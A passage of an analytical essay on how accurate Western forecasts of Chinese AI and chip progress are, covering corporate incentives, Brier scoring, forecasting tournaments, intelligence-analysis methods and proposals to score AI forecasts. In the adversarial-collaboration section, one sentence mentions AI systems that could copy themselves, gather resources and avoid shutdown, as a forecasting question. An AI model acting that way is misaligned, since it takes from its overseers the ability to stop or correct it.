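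He ended by writing that many people who could have criticized the paper more expertly now work for Anthropic, including several former Biden officials, or hope to work there. Tarun Chhabra is one such former official. Transformer names him among those behind the 2022 chip controls, and he later joined Anthropic. In written Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that Washington could control.

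But Chhabra supported chip controls before Anthropic employed him, so the job did not create his opinion. Companies hire people who agree with them, and Cerny and Truex found similar sorting in Washington, where people gravitate toward employers that share their views. Ding's remark raises more concern about people who hope to be hired, because they may stay silent without changing their minds, and nobody can count the critical articles they did not write.

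Ding has professional interests too. He wrote a book arguing that general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and he has maintained since 2018 that Americans overrate Chinese AI. Those commitments might make him slow to accept evidence of rapid change. But he formed his view long before Anthropic published its paper, so he did not adopt it to win this argument.

### When a company argues against its own interest

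Anthropic's positions do not always match its immediate commercial interests. Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, but in January 2026 Amodei compared allowing Nvidia's chip sales to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). In July 2026 Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect US AI companies from competition, which had never been his goal, and do nothing to stop criminals. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a ban would have helped it.

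A laboratory that describes its products as dangerous also takes some commercial risk, because its warnings can prompt restrictions that reduce its sales. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The order came one day after Amodei published an essay on AI policy.

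Anthropic still has an interest in the outcome, and it may expect to gain more from restrictions on Chinese rivals than it loses by annoying an investor. But some of its factual claims are easy to check, and they agree with other estimates. Anthropic reported that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's separate estimate is just under 4%. It put the American lead in models at "at least several months", which agrees with most measurements. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. Anthropic also quoted an estimate of 11 to one, but that estimate assumes the tighter controls the company was asking for.

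### What would show that incentives cause error?

An interested claim is usually weak evidence for what it asserts, but it isn't evidence for the opposite. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that export controls have failed. A chip company would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. After hearing the company say it, the analyst should put the chance at

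0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The statement should barely change the analyst's estimate, because the company would probably have made it whether or not it was true. A statement against the company's own interest is more informative. If a company would concede a point 30% of the time when it is true and only 3% of the time when it is false, the same analyst should raise their estimate that the point is true from 50% to about 91%. (All these percentages are invented.) It would also be a mistake to treat a chip seller's claim as false because of who made it.

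Forecasts that their authors never revise are more revealing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an Anthropic pitch to investors, which said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model trailed by only about three months. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic no longer treated a lasting lead as automatic and said that it depended on what Washington did next. This is a real change, although the new position suits a company that wants tighter controls.

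The new version of Anthropic's argument may also fit every outcome. If Chinese models fall behind, Anthropic can credit the controls, and if they stay close, it can blame smuggling and distillation. Huang's argument has a similar weakness, since he can cite either strong Chinese chips or Nvidia's lost sales as proof that the controls failed. Recent policy offers a partial test. Anthropic called access to foreign data centers a loophole, and Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close it. If the rule works and Washington also curbs smuggling and distillation, but the lag still has not grown by 2028, Anthropic's account would look wrong. If the lag passes 12 months, Huang would find it much harder to call the controls a failure. Other causes, such as a new training method or a change in Beijing's spending, could also change the lag.

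To show that incentives cause errors, researchers would need to separate the effect of incentives from that of opinions people already held. One way is to follow analysts who change jobs or funders and compare their forecast errors before and after the move. If analysts who join a chip company start to overestimate Chinese output, while similar colleagues who stay behind do not, the new employer is a likely cause. If they made the same errors before they moved, the company probably hired them for their views.

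Researchers could adapt Cerny and Truex's experiment to forecasts by asking analysts to predict specific quantities, such as Huawei's chip shipments next year, and randomly choosing which of them must attach their names. A difference between the named and anonymous groups would show that reputation affects what analysts are willing to say. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with the actual figures to see which group was closer. An opinion survey can't show which group is closer to the truth, because an anonymous answer may be more honest and still be wrong.

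## Which corrective practices work, on the evidence?

Researchers have tested several ways of making judgments about other countries more accurate. Few of the tests involved China and hardly any involved AI, so applying the results to assessments of Chinese AI requires care. Scoring judgments against what later happened has the strongest evidence. One of the techniques intelligence agencies teach most widely has done poorly in experiments.

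### How to score a probability

In 2011 IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. The project's volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update them until each question closed.

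The organizers graded everyone with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and so gives a 10% chance that it will not happen. If the event happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If it does not happen, the score is

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.50. Squaring the errors makes honesty the best strategy. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. An analyst who says 90% while believing 60%, perhaps to get an official's attention, should expect a worse average score over many forecasts.

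Many researchers count only the first of the two squares, so their scores run from 0 to 1 and the person who always says 50% gets 0.25. Neither version shows whether a forecaster tends to overrate or underrate China, because both errors are penalized equally. Finding a systematic bias also requires comparing the average forecast with how often the events happened, or using signed errors for quantities such as chip output.

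### Training, teams and averages

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned most of its volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. This table gives the average second-year scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, grouped by how early in a question's life people made their forecasts.

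| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training alone cut the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18% and the two together by 28%. The superforecasters did best by far, but the organizers picked them from the top 2% of the first year and put them in teams together, so their lead reflects talent as well as method. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, but training and teamwork still helped after the researchers adjusted for that. Over the tournament's four years, trained volunteers beat untrained ones by 6% to 12%. The tournament therefore shows that short training and teamwork work for questions that close within a few months.

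Officials have responded to even shorter training. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials of over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Before the survey, a random subset of participants spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274 on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, against 0.291 for the rest. That is a real gain for two minutes of reading, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.250 anyone would get by answering 50% every time. Almost all of the improvement came from added caution, and nobody knows whether it lasted, because each official took the survey only once.

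Friedman also found that officials too readily believed whatever statement they read. He asked half of a group how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs of questions they added up to 110%. Surveys on AI can easily have the same bias. A poll that asks experts only how likely China is to catch up by 2028 will probably produce a higher estimate than one that asks a random half of them how likely China is to stay behind.

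The advice to start from similar past events is harder to follow for China. In the tournament's final year, trained forecasters who reported using comparison cases were more accurate than those who did not, though this is only a correlation. The Hoover Institution essay on failed predictions, however, argues that China is unusual enough for general patterns to mislead. Comparisons can also mislead when they are badly chosen, as the Soviet and American schedules were for forecasting China's first long-range missiles. A forecaster estimating Huawei's output next year would get different answers from Huawei's own past growth, TSMC's early years and other Chinese industries under sanctions.

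Averaging several people's estimates usually improves accuracy too, and most of the gain comes from the first few people. But while averaging removes random errors, it doesn't remove a bias the forecasters share. The five invented forecasts from the start (40, 50, 50, 60 and 75) have an average of 55, which is hardly closer to the outcome of 100 than the typical forecast. If Western analysts of Chinese chips read the same few research firms, a larger panel will mostly make them more confident rather than more accurate.

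### Grading professional analysts

Volunteers and survey answers might tell us little about what intelligence agencies write in finished reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined nearly seven years of reports from a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts. Subject experts established what happened in 1,514 cases. In 94% of them, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that didn't.

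The average Brier score was 0.074 on the scale from 0 to 1. Mandel and Barnes split it into parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first number is the score for giving every event the same probability, equal to how often the events happened overall. The second is the analysts' reward for telling apart events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and the third is their penalty for probabilities that did not match the observed frequencies. The analysts' average forecast was within one percentage point of the overall frequency, so they did not systematically overestimate or underestimate how often events would happen. They were underconfident, however, since events they called 75% likely happened more often than that.

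Mandel and Barnes then adjusted the forecasts after the fact, changing each 75% to 90%, each 25% to 10%, and so on. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to under 5. They chose the correction to fit the same forecasts they tested it on, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller.

The same correction would make Friedman's officials worse, since they needed to move toward 50%. Much of the contrast is probably due to the difference between quick survey answers and reviewed reports that affect an analyst's reputation. Because the right correction can differ in this way, an organization's forecasts have to be scored before anyone can sensibly correct them. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates, which found that they were overconfident at first and improved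 over time.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, suspected that the Canadian questions had been easy. They noted that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year, and that experts rated the difficulty after they knew the outcomes. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored another 2,013 forecasts and found the same accuracy and underconfidence. The reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest. This makes easy topics a less likely explanation, but the short time horizon remains a possible one, and forecasting China's chip output in 2028 is a different task from most of what the Canadians did.

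The Canadians showed that professional assessments can be graded, and they asked analysts only to attach numbers. But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy and so do not know what biases they have. American agencies have run a classified prediction market, in which analysts trade on events, and its first evaluation found it more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on that evaluation, doubted the comparison. The reports contained no numbers, so the evaluators had asked readers to guess what probabilities they implied, and those guesses closely followed the readers' own opinions.

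Mandel and Barnes's Canadian study also had to leave out about 16% of forecasts because they used words such as "could" or "might", and about 20% of the numeric ones because the event was too loosely defined to say whether it had happened. A far larger share of the claims in Western reporting on Chinese AI would fail these tests.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Since the Iraq weapons failure, intelligence agencies have taught analysts structured techniques, fixed procedures meant to prevent bias. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, designed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. An analyst lists every possible explanation across the top of a table and each piece of evidence down the side, marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop analysts from collecting support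 for the answer they started with.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British analysts. Half trained in the method and then used it, while the other half worked however they liked. Everyone received 12 facts about a captured man, along with figures on how common each trait was in four fictional tribes, and had to decide which tribe he belonged to. Nine of the 25 analysts who used the method chose the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 who did not. Guessing would have produced about six in each group.

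Analysts who used the method gave slightly less accurate probabilities, though the difference could have been chance. One reason may be that the method has no step for considering base rates, meaning how common each possibility is to begin with. The tribes' shares of the population ranged from 5% to 45%, which should have strongly affected the estimates. Only three of the analysts who used the method took these shares into account, compared with 13 of those who did not use it.

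Real intelligence is much less tidy than a puzzle with exact figures, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, repeated the test with evidence of varying reliability. The method again gave no advantage. The one favorable result comes from an earlier study of 24 people, described by Dhami and colleagues, in which the method reduced bias among those without experience in analysis but not among those with it.

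On this evidence, the technique has been disappointing as a way to estimate probabilities. But the experiments did not test everything its supporters want from it, because participants were given the list of possible answers and real analysts have to think of them. In 1964 American analysts got the date of China's first nuclear test wrong largely because they had set aside the possibility that its fuel would be uranium. Having to write down every route to an outcome might have helped them, and it might help anyone who assumes that Huawei cannot make AI chips without high-bandwidth memory, but nobody has shown that this routine helps.

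### Rival teams: the 1976 Team B exercise

Another remedy is to ask a second group whether the same evidence supports a different conclusion. The American government tried this in 1976, when a presidential advisory board thought official estimates underrated Soviet strategic weapons. The CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders, together known as Team B, examine the secret data. Two panels studied technical questions, including the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet objectives.

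The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) considered outside review legitimate and praised the exchanges with the technical panels. It was much more critical of the panel on objectives, whose members represented only one part of the range of opinion, so its outcome was "predetermined". The agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known outsiders, and the details leaked to the press were one-sided. The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were right.

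*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of a Soviet official to compare American estimates of missile accuracy with Soviet test results. Accuracy is measured as the radius within which half the warheads land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. Before Team B, American agencies put the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads at about 470 meters. Afterward they generally assumed about 400. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 meters, so the agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy before Team B, and they overestimated it more afterward. If 700 is right, the signed error went from ln(470 ÷ 700), or −0.40, to ln(400 ÷ 700), or −0.56.

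So the part of the exercise that the senators found constructive still seems to have made at least one estimate less accurate. Podvig does not think the 70-meter change mattered much by itself, but combined with an overestimate of the next generation of missiles, it contributed to the belief that a Soviet first strike could soon destroy most American land-based missiles. By his calculation, the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991, ten years after American intelligence reported it.

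Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of its report with an introduction arguing that some of the faults it identified, such as rivalry between agencies and assessing weapons programs in isolation, persist in American assessments of adversaries. Those are fair complaints about method. Team B also accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, which is a real fault and common in the record on China. But critics can correctly identify a flaw in an estimate and still adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

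One-sided rival teams have a bad record, judging by the best-documented case. The committee instead recommended panels that represent a broad range of views, a remedy that is plausible but untested. Under that approach, a panel reviewing the Commerce Department's estimates of Chinese AI chips should include both people who think export controls are failing and people who think they need tightening. The committee also wanted each new estimate to include a note of what had changed since the last one, which would take little effort and help readers of any repeated estimate.

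### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what would change their minds. They have to cooperate from the start, whereas the two sides in Team B worked mostly apart until the drafts were finished.

In a study reported in 2024, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical, discuss the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After about eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved much toward the other.

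The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would shift their views. One of the best was whether independent testers would report that AI systems can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The discussion also revealed some agreement about the long term. The skeptics put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

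The adversarial collaboration on extinction risk produced less agreement than hoped, but it showed that the disagreement was mostly about how fast things will happen. Jeffrey Ding and Anthropic have a similar disagreement over whether military and business uses of AI take weeks or decades to spread. Nobody has tried the method on their dispute, which would suit it better than extinction risk does because much of the evidence will arrive within a few years. For example, they could agree now on what rate of adoption in Chinese manufacturing by the end of 2028 would count against each of them.

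The institute's work also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on good forecasters where AI is concerned. In a 2022 tournament, it asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who had excellent records on elections and wars, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. A panel forecasting Chinese models might also underestimate progress.

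### Independent measures: the dispute over Chinese growth

When analysts doubt an official figure, they can check it against another that should move with it. Economists have done this with China's growth figures for 25 years.

In 2001 Thomas Rawski, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, noticed that China's official output had grown by nearly 25% between 1997 and 2000 while recorded energy use had fallen by almost 13%. Because energy use does not normally fall in a fast-growing industrial economy, he concluded that real growth from 1997 to 2001 was at most a third of the official figure. His argument was sound, but the energy figures turned out to be faulty. The government had ordered thousands of small coal mines to close, and many kept operating without reporting their output. Later revisions to the figures show that energy use rose in those years.

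Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin estimated China's economic growth with the help of satellite measurements of light at night, which Chinese officials cannot adjust. They used the lights to decide how much weight to give other indicators, such as electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, and calculated growth from the weighted mix. Their results, first published in 2017, did not support the fear that the economy had slumped in late 2015, and suggested that growth may have been higher than the government reported.

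Two years later Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song reached the opposite conclusion from tax records. Local officials have a reason to inflate their figures because meeting growth targets helps them earn promotion, but companies do not pay value-added tax on sales they never made. The four researchers estimated that official figures overstated growth by nearly two percentage points a year in the first half of the 2010s. Over six years, that would make the economy about a tenth smaller than reported.

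Both teams used careful methods and evidence from outside the official growth figures, and they studied overlapping periods, but they disagree about whether those figures are too high or too low. Night lights miss much of what a service economy produces, while tax receipts also change when collection gets stricter or laxer. The same satellite data can also support the opposite conclusion. In 2022, Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, used them to compare countries and found that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

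Independent measures have therefore helped identify implausible numbers but have not established the true ones. A second measure helps only to the extent that its errors are unrelated to the first one's, which is hard to know in advance, as Rawski's case shows. The two ChinaTalk estimates of Chinese compute seemed to be an ideal check because one counted supply and the other demand, but the demand estimate turned out to count idle chips twice.

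### What carries over to Chinese AI

Some model testers already fix their tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The best evidence for this practice comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American heart trials before and after 2000, when researchers began having to declare their main outcome beforehand. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones. Other things changed in those years too, but the practice very probably works. No one has measured its effect on AI evaluations. A panel with mixed views could check the choice of tests for bias.

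Direct evidence supports held-out benchmarks. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had learned from the old ones, while the strongest models did about equally well on both. A private test can expose inflated scores, but evaluators should not assume that every developer has inflated them. CAISI also checked for the opposite problem, scores that are too low. Before trusting its own low scores for V4 Pro, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, which makes it less likely that a faulty setup caused them.

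Publishing estimates as ranges is a plausible corrective but a weak one by itself, because people draw ranges too narrowly. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, business students gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and the answer fell outside about four times in ten. A range is trustworthy only once someone has checked how often the same analyst's earlier ranges contained the right answer. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals on chip production, so a reader could check in a few years whether about nine in ten contained the true figure.

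Scoring forecasts requires an archive of them with dates and outcomes. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that competitions scored on equal terms show which people or methods do better on which topics, and so improve debate. The tournament results support this for world politics. Plenty of forecasts about Chinese AI could go into such an archive now.

| Forecast | When to score it | What could go wrong |
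|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Huawei makes 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 | 2027 | Market researchers count shipments, not production |
| scaling01: Chinese models match Claude Mythos Preview after about 11 months | March 2027 | The Epoch index may change its tests |
| Huawei: training version of the Ascend 960 three quarters early | Early 2027 | A launch is not volume production |
| Epoch AI: with only Chinese memory, Huawei makes about 1% of Nvidia's compute in 2028 | 2029 | Smuggled memory would void the condition |
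| Anthropic: a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens controls | 2028 | Washington may tighten them only in part |

Most forecasts about Chinese AI need rewriting before anyone can grade them. "Will IDC report that Huawei shipped more than 1.2 million Ascend cards in China in 2026?" has a source, a threshold and a date, and people on both sides can put a probability on it. An archive also has to collect forecasts when people make them, because one assembled afterward will fill up with famous mistakes, like most lists of errors about China.

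The prediction market Polymarket has let people bet each month on which company will lead the Arena ranking, with Chinese companies among the choices. No Chinese company won in 2025, but those results are very weak evidence about bias, because a bettor who expected China to be three months behind and one who expected it to be two years behind would both have bet correctly on an American company. A question on the number of Arena points between the best American and best Chinese models would distinguish these two forecasts.

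Reading Chinese sources in the original has corrected specific errors, including the belief that China has a national social credit score, but no experiment has measured how much it improves forecasts. Researchers could easily run one by giving half of a group of analysts the Chinese documents or full translations, giving the other half only English-language coverage, and asking both to predict what regulators or companies will do in the next six months.

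### When the outcome stays secret

Every method that works depends on learning what happened. Podvig could check the missile estimates only because a Soviet official's papers had reached an American archive, and by then the decisions based on them were long past. The number of chips each Chinese laboratory holds and what Party leaders privately believe about AGI may stay secret for as long.

Agencies can score some of their forecasts about secret matters internally, as the Canadians did, using staff who can read classified material, but only where the agency eventually learns the truth. Analysts can also forecast events that a secret would probably cause. For example, if a Chinese laboratory has far more chips than outsiders think, it should release large models more often and offer them to more customers at lower prices. An analyst who repeatedly forecast such events correctly would deserve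 more trust about the hidden cause, though other causes could produce the same events.

Scoring forecasts on visible outcomes draws attention to questions with quick, clear answers. A tournament on Chinese AI would soon have hundreds of forecasts about benchmark scores and hardly any about whether Beijing would slow down in a crisis. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the Brier score penalizes false alarms and missed disasters equally, while politicians treat them differently. After a public failure, analysts tend to focus on not repeating the last mistake. An agency criticized for missing DeepSeek might start overrating every new Chinese model, which for a while would look like improvement.

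For questions with no foreseeable answer, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021 a substitute for scoring forecasts against the truth. They split forecasters into groups and reward each group for predicting the other's estimate, on the theory that careful reasoning is what the groups will have in common. On questions whose answers later came out, this worked about as well as scoring against the truth. For China-watching, the weakness is that the method can also reward a shared mistake. In 1950 the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force all agreed with the CIA that China would probably stay out of Korea that year, and this method would have rewarded all five.
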